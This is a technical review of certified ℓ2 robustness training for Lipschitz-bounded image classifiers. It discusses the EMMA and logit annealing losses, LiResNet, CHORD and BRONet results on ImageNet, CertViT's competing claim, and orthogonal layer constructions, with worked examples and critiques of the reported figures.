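The ratio in step 1 is the radius within which class i's logit provably can't exceed class y's. If the ratio exceeds ε, EMMA adds ε · K_yi to class i's logit, which is the most that a perturbation of length ε could take off the margin. If the ratio is between 0 and ε, EMMA adds just enough to make the two logits equal. If class i's logit is already higher, EMMA adds nothing, because cross-entropy already penalizes it.

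Take ε = 36/255, or about 0.141, and a correct class with logit 2.0. Three rivals illustrate the three cases:

| Rival | Logit | K | Ratio before clipping | κ | Added to logit | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.565 | 1.765 |
| C | 2.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |

The loss is ln(1 + e⁰ + e^−0.235 + e^0.3) = ln 4.14, or about 1.42. Cross-entropy on the original logits would be 1.31. The gradient on each rival's logit equals that rival's softmax probability, which is 0.24 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.33 for C, so one update lowers all three logits.

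EMMA treats κ_i as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise training would not push back rivals like A. For A, κ_i · K_yi equals f_y − f_i, so the new logit is f_i + (f_y − f_i) = f_y, whatever the weights are. If the gradient also passed through κ_i, A's own logit and its K would cancel out. Rivals like A are the most important to push back, since they trail the correct class but could still overtake it within the radius.

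With κ_i held at 0.05, the new logit is f_i + 0.05 · K_yi, and gradient descent can reduce it by lowering either the rival's logit or K_yi. EMMA then recomputes κ_i. If the update widened the certified radius against A, κ_i increases, and it can keep increasing with later updates until it reaches ε. Each rival therefore has its own training radius, which grows as the network improves. For B and C, clipping makes κ_i constant, so stopping the gradient has no effect.

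The clipping also limits the loss on correctly classified images. For these images, no other class's new logit can exceed f_y, so the loss is at most the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for ImageNet.

### Why a fixed margin does worse

A simpler design adds the full ε · K_yi to every wrong class, however small the current margin is. This fixed-margin loss is the pairwise version of Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training. Hu, Zou and colleagues found that a fixed margin did worse than EMMA.

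The likely reason is that, while the Lipschitz bound is still large, reducing it slightly lowers the loss far more than any modest improvement in the logits could. If every K in the table were 50 times larger, the fixed-margin loss would raise rival B's logit from 1.2 to 29.4, and the loss would be 27.4. Almost all of the gradient would fall on B, the rival with the lowest original logit. Reducing the network's bound by 1 percent would lower the loss by 0.28.

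Under EMMA, A and B would both tie with the correct class, the loss would be 1.47, and the same 1 percent reduction would lower it by only about 0.002. With a fixed margin, early updates therefore mostly shrink the bound, before the network has learned to tell the classes apart. EMMA lets the network learn to classify first and increases the required radius as the margins grow.

### The training radius

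Hu, Zou and colleagues also increase ε itself during training, on a schedule that ends at twice the test radius, or 72/255 for a test radius of 36/255. They train beyond the test radius because a network usually has smaller margins on new images than on its training images.

Later systems also train with radii larger than the test radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BRONet, sets EMMA's radius to 72/255 for ImageNet and 108/255 for CIFAR. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with a maximum radius of 1.5 times the test radius.

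Training for a larger radius lowers clean accuracy. The largest LipNeXt network reached a clean accuracy of 57.0 percent when trained for a test radius of 36/255 and 41.0 percent when trained for a radius of 1.

### How much EMMA adds

In the comparison by Hu, Zou and colleagues, replacing GloRo TRADES with EMMA raised certified accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The gains were larger on datasets with more classes, as expected if the problem was switching between rival classes.

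The smallest gains could easily be noise. The paper's own tables disagree by more than that on Tiny-ImageNet, where one gives 30.3 percent certified accuracy and another 30.0 percent. (LipNeXt has since reached 35.0 percent on that dataset.)

The team never compared EMMA with the older loss on ImageNet, where the argument for EMMA should apply most strongly. It is therefore unknown how much EMMA contributed to LiResNet's ImageNet result.

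### Certificate regularization

Networks made of orthogonal layers have a fixed Lipschitz bound, so a wider margin directly means a larger certified radius. Their designers can therefore reward the margin itself. Certificate regularization, which Lai and colleagues trace to a 2022 paper by Singla, Singla and Feizi, does this by subtracting a reward from the cross-entropy:

loss = CE − γ · max(M, 0).

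Here M is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the incorrect classes, and γ sets the size of the reward. The reward is meant to keep widening margins after cross-entropy has largely stopped doing so. Like GloRo's ⊥ logit, it depends on only one incorrect class at a time.

Lai and colleagues point out that the gradient of this reward jumps from zero to its full size when an image becomes correctly classified, which makes training less stable. The gradient also doesn't shrink as the margin widens, so images with wide margins can dominate an update that should also improve the others. In their experiments, networks trained this way tended to have wider margins but lower clean accuracy.

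### The logit annealing loss

Lai and colleagues designed the logit annealing loss to widen small margins without continuing to reward large ones. It first subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's logit, divides all the logits by a temperature T, and applies softmax. If p is the resulting probability of the correct class, the loss is

loss = −T · (1 − p)^β · log p.

The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The offset ξ subtracts 2 from the correct class's lead over the other classes, so an image needs a wide margin before its loss becomes small. Lai and colleagues adapted the offset and temperature from an earlier loss for Lipschitz networks. The factor (1 − p)^β, which they call the annealing mechanism, follows focal loss, which was developed for object detection and gives easy examples less weight.

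With only two classes, one can calculate how fast each loss falls as the margin grows. This rate measures how strongly an image influences the next update:

| Margin | Cross-entropy | With certificate regularization (γ = 0.5) | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

An image with a margin of 2 has almost as much influence on training as a misclassified one under certificate regularization, but very little under logit annealing. In a network with Lipschitz constant 1, the √2 · L rule requires a margin of 0.2 to certify an image at 36/255, and 0.6 at 108/255. Logit annealing therefore keeps widening margins well past what the benchmark radius requires before its effect fades.

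The annealing starts later when an image has many close rival classes. With one rival at a margin of 2, p is 0.5 and the factor (1 − p)⁵ is 0.03. With ten rivals at that margin, p is 0.09 and the factor is 0.62. So on a dataset with 1,000 classes, the loss may down-weight far fewer images than the two-class table implies.

Lai and colleagues compared the three losses on CIFAR-100. The median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization also spread the radii more widely, with a variance of 0.100, against 0.080 for logit annealing and 0.073 for cross-entropy. The wider spread fits the idea that certificate regularization gives some images more margin than necessary.

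Networks whose layers have adjustable norms still need EMMA alongside logit annealing. The logit annealing formula contains no Lipschitz bound, so such a network could satisfy the offset by scaling up its weights, which would widen the margins and raise the bound by the same factor. Most of BRONet's layers are orthogonal, but its first layers have adjustable norms. Lai and colleagues therefore use EMMA to raise the wrong classes' logits, and then apply logit annealing in place of cross-entropy.

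### The capacity argument and its limits

Lai and colleagues justify the annealing factor by arguing that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity to fit data. If a network can't give every image a wide margin, training should stop widening margins that are already sufficient and use the network's capacity on other images.

They support this with a theorem about the ramp loss, which is 1 for a margin of zero or less, 0 for a margin of at least τ, and falls in a straight line between the two. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training images,

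average training ramp loss ≥ P − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

P is the probability that the network misclassifies a new image. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks of the given type, scored by the ramp loss, can match random plus and minus signs. A small R means low capacity. If R is small and P is large, the training loss can't be close to zero, so many training images must have narrow margins. Lai and colleagues show that the certificate regularization term equals the ramp loss minus 1 when γ = 1/τ and τ is the largest margin, so the same limit applies to it.

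The theorem rearranges a standard generalization result that a low-capacity model can't do much better on its training data than on new data. It doesn't prove that a Lipschitz network must make many errors. If P is close to zero, the inequality places no useful limit on the margins.

The link from a small Lipschitz constant to low capacity is even weaker. Lai and colleagues bound R by L/τ times the average ℓ2 length of the training images. A uniformly mid-grey ImageNet image has length 194, so the bound is about 194 when L = τ = 1. But R can't exceed ½ for any network, because the ramp loss lies between 0 and 1. The bound therefore doesn't show that R is small, and adding images doesn't reduce it, because it depends on their average length.

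A small Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself prevent certification. Leino and colleagues proved, for global Lipschitz constants, that a suitable function exists whenever differently labelled images are far enough apart. In that case, any shortage of capacity must come from the architecture or from training.

The better evidence for limited capacity is experimental. In the networks that Lai and colleagues examined, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased the reward γ. LiResNet's failure to overfit CIFAR-10 is further evidence. Results from LipNeXt suggest that this limit can be raised, however. LipNeXt also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but widening it from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent on a 400-class subset of ImageNet.

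Hu, Leino and colleagues, who developed CHORD LiResNet, instead think that Lipschitz networks use much of their capacity to memorize hard images, including outliers and images very close to a decision boundary, and that this doesn't improve robustness. Logit annealing saves capacity on easy images but gives hard ones a large weight, as the first row of the two-class table shows. If they are right, some of the saved capacity goes to images that contribute little to robustness.

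The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the annealing factor. Lai and colleagues tried β = 1, 3, 5 and 7 on CIFAR-100 with a LipConvNet, a simpler network of orthogonal convolutions. Certified accuracy stayed between 35.5 and 35.7 percent at radius 36/255, but at 108/255 it fell steadily from 17.19 percent with β = 1 to 16.05 percent with β = 7. They report no run with β = 0, which would remove the annealing and keep the offset and temperature, so those two settings may account for most of the improvement.

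### Results on ImageNet

Lai and colleagues tested the loss on ImageNet in two architectures, and on LiResNet both with and without two million generated training images. Certified accuracy is at 36/255:

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy, without → with logit annealing (%) | Certified accuracy, without → with logit annealing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | no | 47.3 → 47.8 | 35.3 → 36.6 |
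| LiResNet | yes | 50.9 → 51.0 | 38.4 → 39.4 |
| BRONet | no | 48.8 → 49.3 | 36.4 → 37.6 |

The gain is between 1.0 and 1.3 points each time, and clean accuracy also rises slightly. The gains are larger at 72/255 and 108/255, between 1.6 and 2.1 points. Without generated images, BRONet with logit annealing certifies 2.3 points more than the LiResNet baseline at 36/255. The loss accounts for more than half of that difference, and changes to the layers account for the rest.

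The baseline was almost certainly trained using EMMA with ordinary cross-entropy, so the table shows what logit annealing adds to EMMA. The paper doesn't name the baseline's loss outright, but Lai and colleagues write that they reran LiResNet "in the same setting", and they describe EMMA as its regularization method. LiResNet's convolutions also have adjustable norms, so it needs a loss that includes the Lipschitz bound. In addition, the rerun with generated images comes within 0.1 points of the 38.3 percent that Hu, Leino and colleagues published for CHORD LiResNet.

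The ImageNet gain is more credible because Lai and colleagues chose T, ξ and β on CIFAR-100 with a LipConvNet and didn't adjust them for ImageNet. Further tuning might increase the gain.

Logit annealing had mixed results on smaller datasets. It raised BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 2.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but the larger BRONet gained only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. The smaller BRONet lost 2.0 points at radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their results at large radii are less consistent.

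They also suggest that the loss works better on larger datasets, citing a comparison with plain cross-entropy on LipConvNets. At 36/255, the gain was largest on Tiny-ImageNet, at 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 on each CIFAR dataset. But at 108/255, it was smallest on Tiny-ImageNet, at 1.3 points, compared with 3.4 on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100. Against cross-entropy with certificate regularization, the gain at 36/255 ranged from 0 to 1.1 points, depending on the dataset, the width and the type of orthogonal layer.

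Hu and colleagues returned to EMMA to train LipNeXt. They report no comparison with logit annealing, so their choice isn't evidence that EMMA is better. LipNeXt certifies 41.2 percent of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, and whether logit annealing would raise that figure is an open question.

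## The first certified accuracies on ImageNet

*Scaling in Depth* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the LiResNet paper, reported a certified accuracy of 14.2 percent on ImageNet at radius 1. The final version, published later that year, added a second network with a certified accuracy of 35.0 percent at the smaller radius of 36/255. Later papers mostly compare their results with the second figure.

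### The 36/255 result

The network has 12 linear residual blocks with 588 channels and takes images of 224×224 pixels. Hu, Zou and colleagues trained it on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs for 400 epochs, in batches of 1,024 images. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so training took roughly 500,000 weight updates. They generated extra training images only for the three smaller datasets, not for ImageNet. For their later LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues timed LiResNet on eight newer H100 GPUs at 5.3 minutes per epoch, or about 35 hours for 400 epochs.

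Averaged over three runs, the network classified 45.6 percent of the 50,000 validation images correctly and certified 35.0 percent (LipNeXt now certifies 41.2 percent). The other 10.6 percent were classified correctly but could not be proved robust. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers get around 80 percent right, about 34 points more than this network, so low clean accuracy reduced the certified accuracy much more than failed proofs did.

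Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Randomized smoothing needs on the order of 100,000 network evaluations per image, and papers on it usually test only 500 images, 1 percent of the validation set. For an accuracy near 35 percent, the standard error is 2.1 points with 500 images and 0.2 points with all 50,000.

### The radius-1 result

Radius 1 is a common choice in work on randomized smoothing. The network that Hu, Zou and colleagues trained for it has 18 blocks, also with 588 channels. It reached 23.0 percent clean accuracy and 14.2 percent certified accuracy. Under an attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for an adversarial perturbation by following the gradient of the loss, it still classified 18.8 percent of the images correctly. The true robust accuracy lies between 14.2 and 18.8 percent, so at most 4.6 percent of the images are robustly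 classified but not certified.

The LipNeXt paper gives LiResNet's clean accuracy at radius 1 as 18.8 percent. This is almost certainly a copying error, since it equals the accuracy under attack, and the first LiResNet paper gives 23.0 percent in two tables. LipNeXt's best clean accuracy at this radius is 41.0 percent, so the improvement is 18.0 points, not the 22.2 its comparison implies. This does not affect the certified accuracies, which are 14.2 percent for LiResNet and 22.4 percent for LipNeXt.

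### Three parameter counts and a re-run

Published sizes for "LiResNet" on ImageNet are 51, 86 and 98 million parameters. The 86 million figure is for the 12-block network from 2023. Lai and colleagues reported the 98 million figure for the later CHORD version, which they retrained for their BRONet paper. That version has eight extra fully connected layers, each 2,048 values wide, and a shorter feature vector.

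Counting the weights layer by layer reproduces both totals:

| Part | 2023 network (millions) | Network in the 2025 re-run (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 12 convolutional blocks | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Neck, convolution | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Neck, fully connected layer | 38.5 | 19.3 |
| Eight extra fully connected layers | none | 33.6 |
| Head | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Total | 85.8 | 98.1 |

This count assumes that the convolution in the neck keeps 588 channels. According to the appendix to the 2023 paper, the convolution doubles them, which would bring that network to 130 million parameters, so the description probably doesn't match the network the team trained.

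The figure of 51 million comes from the LipNeXt paper, which lists LiResNet's results at both radii in one row. It matches neither network, since the 18-block network has 56 million weights in its convolutions alone and the 12-block network has 86 million in total.

Lai and colleagues did the re-run without generated images as a baseline for logit annealing, training on eight H100 GPUs and averaging three runs. It reached 47.3 percent clean accuracy, with certified accuracies of 35.3 percent at 36/255, 25.1 percent at 72/255 and 16.9 percent at 108/255. The network and training settings had changed, so this isn't an exact replication of the 2023 experiment, but it shows that a second group could train a LiResNet on ImageNet and certify about 35 percent of the images at 36/255.

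In the re-run, certified accuracy also drops by 8 to 12 points with each additional 36/255 of radius, and radius 1 is about seven such steps. If the decline continued in the same way, this network would certify only a few percent of images at radius 1, which is why that radius needs a separate network.

### How large the radii are

The same radius allows a smaller change per value when an image has more values. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 of them, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. Spread evenly, a perturbation of a given length therefore changes each value by only a seventh as much. The table gives the largest even change, in steps of the usual 0–255 scale:

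| Where the change falls | Values changed | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value | 1 | 36 | 255 |
| One pixel, all three colours | 3 | 21 | 147 |
| One 14×14 patch | 588 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| The whole image | 150,528 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

At radius 1, an attacker could turn one dark grey pixel almost white, which a careful viewer would notice. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the whole image, each colour value would change by less than one step, which nobody could see.

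Image files usually store values in whole steps of 1/255, which restricts the attacker further. Changing n values by one step each produces a perturbation of length √n/255, so an attacker can alter at most 36² = 1,296 values, or 0.9 percent of the image, within radius 36/255. Within radius 1, the limit is 255² = 65,025 values, or 43 percent.

Many harmless changes fall outside both radii. Brightening every value by one step gives a perturbation of length 1.52. When a program resizes a photograph and rounds the results to whole steps, the rounding errors typically have a length of about 0.44, three times the smaller radius of 36/255. A certificate at that radius therefore doesn't guarantee that the rounded and unrounded versions get the same label.

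### Which image the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the 224×224 array that enters the network. Most ImageNet photographs are larger and must be shrunk and cropped first. Changes outside the crop have no effect on the prediction. Inside the crop, shrinking usually weakens a perturbation. For example, if each pixel of the small image is the average of a 2×2 block in the original, shrinking at least halves the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, so a certificate at 36/255 on the small image covers changes of up to 72/255 to the original. Enlarging a small photograph usually strengthens a perturbation.

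Hu, Zou and colleagues give the input size, but not how they cropped the validation images or scaled the pixel values. Many ImageNet programs divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, about 0.225 on the 0–1 scale, before the image enters the network. If the team measured the radius after that division, 36/255 would be only about 0.032 on the 0–1 scale, rather than 0.141. They write the radius as a fraction of 255, which suggests they measured it on the 0–1 scale, as other papers do, but they don't state this.

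### Accuracy and the number of classes

Certified accuracy was much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the images have the same size. To find out how much the number of classes matters, Hu, Zou and colleagues shuffled ImageNet's 1,000 classes, took the first 100, 200 and so on, and trained the 18-block network on each subset at radius 1:

| Classes | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
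|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.5 | 37.4 |
| 200 | 40.2 | 27.5 |
| 300 | 34.6 | 23.1 |
| 400 | 31.0 | 20.4 |
| 500 | 28.9 | 18.9 |
| 700 | 26.3 | 16.6 |
| 1,000 | 23.0 | 14.2 |

A second shuffle gave 34.3 percent certified accuracy with 100 classes, so the choice of classes matters in small subsets. With 400 classes, the accuracies from the two shuffles differed by only 0.1 points.

The team also trained the same architecture without any robustness objective, and that network lost only about 10 points of accuracy when the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000. The paper reports a 30-point loss for the robust network on both measures, but its table shows losses of 27.5 points in clean accuracy and 23.2 points in certified accuracy. The gap between the two networks is still large, and it is larger in relative terms because certified accuracy falls by 62 percent.

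Certified accuracy falls by about a quarter each time the number of classes doubles, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about −0.42. Clean accuracy falls more slowly, with an exponent of about −0.34. Hu, Zou and colleagues noticed the pattern but didn't know whether it would hold for other datasets and architectures.

LipNeXt's results suggest that it holds for at least one other architecture. The 4,096-channel LipNeXt certified 30.0 percent at radius 1 on 400 classes and 21.1 percent on all 1,000. This relative loss of 30 percent is the same as LiResNet's over that range, although LipNeXt is larger and more accurate at both class counts.

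Hu, Zou and colleagues also point out that certified accuracy on the 100-class subset is close to their result on CIFAR-100, which was 36.3 percent at the time. The radius is 1 on the subset and 36/255 on CIFAR-100, but spread evenly over the image, both allow a change of about 0.65/255 per value. The match therefore supports the idea that the number of classes matters more than the resolution. Their other comparison, between the 200-class subset (27.5 percent) and Tiny-ImageNet (29.2 percent), is weaker evidence because the radius on Tiny-ImageNet allows only half as much change per value.

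The team mainly suggests that more classes hurt a robust network much more than an ordinary one because a robust network must keep a gap of 2ε between every pair of differently labelled regions, which becomes harder as the boundaries multiply. The images leave plenty of room for these gaps, since two unrelated ImageNet photographs typically lie more than 100 apart and the gap at radius 1 only has to be 2. If this explanation is right, the difficulty is in learning suitable boundaries.

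They also blame ImageNet's labels. Other researchers have found that many are wrong, and many photographs show several objects but carry one label. If a picture labelled "dog" also shows a ball, the network must either learn to ignore the ball or give the two classes nearly equal scores, in which case it can't certify its prediction. The team suggests other goals for these images, such as proving that the correct class stays among the top few.

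The experiment doesn't test any of these explanations directly. It varies only the number of classes, which also changes the number of training images. If mislabelled images are equally common in every subset, they can't alone explain the decline as the number of classes grows. Photographs with several objects could, because a ball in the background makes the label ambiguous only if "ball" is one of the classes. Retraining on images with a single, checked label would separate this effect from the difficulty of learning many class boundaries.

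### Was LiResNet first?

According to the abstract of the final paper, Hu and colleagues were the first to bring "fast deterministic robustness guarantees" to ImageNet. The nearest rival is *CertViT* (Gupta and Verma, 2023), a method for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use an operation called attention to exchange information between them. Gupta and Verma started with transformers that others had trained on ImageNet and replaced the standard attention with a variant that has a Lipschitz bound. They then alternated between shrinking each layer's weights and correcting them to keep the layer's outputs close to the original ones, and finally fine-tuned the whole network.

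They applied this to 14 transformers and reported certified accuracy at 36/255. The smallest standard model, ViT-T/16, reached 57.9 percent clean and 21.7 percent certified accuracy. The equally small DeiT-T reached 67.2 and 17.3 percent. The other 12 models had zero certified accuracy because their Lipschitz bounds, which ranged from 73 to 41 billion, remained too large.

Gupta and Verma submitted their paper on 1 February 2023, shortly after the first LiResNet version appeared in January. Their certified accuracy at radius 36/255 predates LiResNet's 35.0 percent, which appeared only in the final version. But every image certified at radius 1 is also certified at 36/255, so the January network already had a certified accuracy of at least 14.2 percent at the smaller radius. The final LiResNet paper nevertheless states that nobody had reported certified accuracy for vision transformers on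 common datasets, which was no longer true.

The CertViT figures may also not be guarantees. Standard vision transformers contain layer normalization, which divides each feature vector by its own standard deviation. As with batch normalization, features that vary little get a large multiplier. Programs limit the multiplier by adding a small constant to the variance, typically 10⁻⁶, but the slope can still reach about 1,000. Gupta and Verma explain how they bound the attention, the patch layer and the fully connected layers, but don't mention layer normalization. If their networks kept it and the bound left it out, the certificates aren't valid.

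The reported bound of 10.9 for ViT-T/16 is suspiciously small. The model has 12 blocks with two residual branches each. Under the usual bound of 1 + K_g per branch, the product over 24 branches stays below 10.9 only if K_g averages about 0.1, unless other layers shrink the signal. Yet constraining the network's weights lowered its clean accuracy by less than five points. Gupta and Verma's results on smaller data are also puzzling, because a 12-layer transformer certified only 2.3 percent on Tiny-ImageNet, which has a fifth as many classes as ImageNet. Pre-training on ImageNet and the smaller change per value could explain part of that difference.

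Hu, Zou and colleagues also tried transformers, after removing layer normalization and replacing attention with operations that have a Lipschitz bound. On CIFAR-10, the version that kept a form of attention reached a certified accuracy of 56.6 percent, and the best version, which mixed the patches with fixed weights, reached 63.3 percent. A LiResNet of the same depth and width reached 66.9 percent. These results make 21.7 percent on ImageNet from a lightly modified transformer harder to believe, though they don't rule out a certified transformer there. LiResNet was therefore the first on ImageNet with ℓ2 guarantees computed from a Lipschitz bound, by a few days if CertViT's certificates are valid and by longer if they aren't.

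## Orthogonal layers in the dense part and in the convolutions

LiResNet (2023) penalizes every layer's spectral norm during training rather than constraining it. CHORD LiResNet (2024) makes the fully connected (dense) layers orthogonal instead, and BRONet (2025) does the same for most of the convolutions.

### Why orthogonal layers keep the bound tight

A stack of orthogonal layers and MinMax activations has a product bound of 1, and this bound is tight. Backpropagation computes the gradient of f_j − f_i by multiplying w_j − w_i by the transpose of each layer in turn, from the last to the first. The transpose of a square orthogonal matrix preserves length, and MinMax only reorders the entries, so the gradient has length ‖w_j − w_i‖ at almost every input. This is exactly the rate K_ji that the certificate uses, and a small perturbation in the right direction reduces the margin that fast.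 Over longer distances the certificate can still be too conservative, because the steepest direction changes along the way.

The same holds for layers that output fewer values than they take in, if their rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, because the transpose of such a matrix also preserves length. Layers that output more values than they take in can shorten the gradient.

Limiting only the largest singular value still allows the smaller ones to weaken the gradients. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes a Lipschitz-bounded object detector, gives this as its reason for using orthogonal convolutions.

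### Why power iteration struggles with large dense layers

GloRo training can make a layer nearly orthogonal, but only slowly. Power iteration finds the input direction u that the layer W stretches most, and the penalty then reduces W along that direction alone. A dense layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs has 2,048 singular values, and training has to make all of them nearly equal.

This becomes harder as the layer gets closer to orthogonal. If the two largest singular values are 1.00 and 0.99, the first direction's component grows relative to the second's by only 2 percent per round of power iteration. A tenfold increase in that ratio takes about 115 rounds, while GloRo used five per training step. The estimated norm is then still nearly right, but u is a mixture of several directions, so the gradient acts on the wrong one.

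Hu, Leino and colleagues, who designed CHORD LiResNet, cite Leino's earlier result that a reliable gradient takes more rounds when the singular vectors have more entries. They argue that convolutions are less affected because the length of their singular vectors depends only on the kernel size. That can't be the full explanation, since a convolution's singular vectors have as many entries as the feature map, or 150,528 in the ImageNet LiResNet. A likelier reason is that a small kernel treats similar spatial frequencies similarly, so penalizing one singular value also lowers many others.

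The training curves are consistent with dense layers becoming orthogonal slowly. On CIFAR-10, a network with penalized dense layers lagged behind the alternatives at first, but after roughly 300 to 600 epochs it overtook two designs that limit the norm by construction.

### The Cholesky layer

CHORD stands for "Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense". The program stores an unconstrained matrix V and converts it into an orthogonal matrix W:

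1. Compute VVᵀ, which is symmetric and, if V is invertible, positive definite.
2. Find its Cholesky factor, the lower triangular matrix L with positive diagonal entries for which LLᵀ = VVᵀ.
3. Solve L·W = V for W.

The result is orthogonal because W = L⁻¹V, and so

WWᵀ = L⁻¹ · VVᵀ · (L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹ · LLᵀ · (L⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

Suppose V has rows (3, 4) and (2, 1). Then VVᵀ has rows (25, 10) and (10, 5), and L has rows (5, 0) and (2, 1). The first row of L·W = V is 5w₁ = (3, 4), so w₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The second is 2w₁ + w₂ = (2, 1), so w₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular.

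This is the Gram–Schmidt process. The first row keeps its direction, and each later row loses its components along the earlier rows. Because L is triangular, solving for W needs no matrix inverse. Hu, Leino and colleagues report that this method is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform, an older way to make a matrix orthogonal.

The residual version of the layer applies the procedure to I + V instead of V. When V is zero, W is the identity, so a deep stack of these layers initially passes its input through almost unchanged. The layer still computes a single product Wx, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 whatever V becomes.

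Starting near the identity also reduces numerical error. Forming VVᵀ squares the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, so the procedure loses precision when V is close to singular. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of orthogonal layers, adds a small multiple of the identity to VVᵀ before factoring it. This makes the singular values of W slightly smaller than 1, so the bound still holds.

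The method also works for a matrix with fewer rows than columns. In the ImageNet network, the last layer of the neck reduces 9,408 numbers to 2,048, and VVᵀ is only 2,048×2,048. Computing VVᵀ for one of the square dense layers takes as many multiplications as running 2,048 images through that layer. Training does this computation once per step, regardless of batch size. After training, the program can compute W once and store it.

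### What the dense layers contribute

Hu, Leino and colleagues started from a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels and added one change after another. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 36/255, with generated training images in every row:

| Change, added to those above it | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 70.0 | 41.5 |
| Eight dense layers with penalized norms | 73.4 (+3.4) | 43.6 (+2.1) |
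| Cholesky orthogonalization in the neck | 74.5 (+1.1) | 44.9 (+1.3) |
| CHORD layers in place of the eight dense layers | 75.6 (+1.1) | 46.5 (+1.6) |
| Better use of generated images | 78.1 (+2.5) | 50.1 (+3.6) |

On CIFAR-10, the extra layers helped more than making them orthogonal, but on CIFAR-100 the two orthogonalization steps added 2.9 points and the extra layers 2.1. Using sixteen penalized dense layers instead of eight added only another 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100.

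Dense layers add weights with little extra computation. In the ImageNet network, a dense layer of width 2,048 has 4.2 million weights and uses each of them once per image. A convolution in the backbone has 3.1 million weights but applies them at 256 positions, which takes about 190 times as many multiplications as the dense layer. Lipschitz networks tend to underfit, so the extra capacity mostly helps, whereas in ordinary networks large dense layers tend to overfit.

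The team then compared seven ways to control the Lipschitz constant of the dense layers, using the same backbone, data and settings. Three of them produce orthogonal matrices: CHORD, the Cayley transform and the matrix exponential. The Cayley transform and the matrix exponential start from a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and compute (I + A)⁻¹(I − A) and exp(A), respectively. AOL, the almost orthogonal layer, rescales the columns of a matrix so that its norm is at most 1. SLL and Sandwich layers include their own activation, and each layer as a whole has Lipschitz constant 1.

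| Dense layer | CIFAR-10, 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 108/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo penalty | 77.0 | 52.4 | 48.2 | 27.0 |
| AOL | 75.4 | 50.0 | not reported | not reported |
| SLL | 75.6 | 52.3 | 48.9 | 27.3 |
| Sandwich | 76.1 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 27.1 |
| Cayley | 77.2 | 52.1 | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| Matrix exponential | 78.1 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 28.8 |
| CHORD | 78.1 | 53.5 | 50.1 | 29.0 |

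At 36/255, the three orthogonal layers rank highest on both datasets, though Cayley beats the penalized layer by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. CHORD and the matrix exponential are practically tied, so CHORD is preferable because it is faster. On the same A100 machine, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 32.4 seconds with CHORD, 37.8 with Cayley and 51.2 with the matrix exponential.

Neither experiment includes Cholesky layers without the added identity, so the gain from replacing the eight penalized layers with CHORD combines the effects of orthogonality and a better starting point.

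The gain also seems much smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the same layers added 5.6 points of certified accuracy. When Lai and colleagues re-ran the CHORD version on ImageNet without generated images, its certified accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than that of the 2023 network. This comparison is rough because the two runs come from different groups.

### Block reflectors

CHORD LiResNet kept penalized convolutions because orthogonalizing them would have meant Fourier transforms of every feature map, which Hu, Leino and colleagues considered too expensive for large models. Lai and colleagues reduced the cost with a cheaper kind of orthogonal matrix, the block reflector, which gives the BRO layer ("block reflector orthogonal") its name:

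W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

V is an m × n matrix with n < m, and V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the column space of V. Subtracting this projection twice from the vector reverses the part in that space and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same.

For V = (1, 1)ᵀ, VᵀV is 2 and VVᵀ is the 2×2 matrix of ones. W therefore has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), and it maps (a, b) to (−b, −a). The vector (1, 1) becomes (−1, −1), and (1, −1) is unchanged. The vector (3, 1) becomes (−1, −3), which has the same length, √10.

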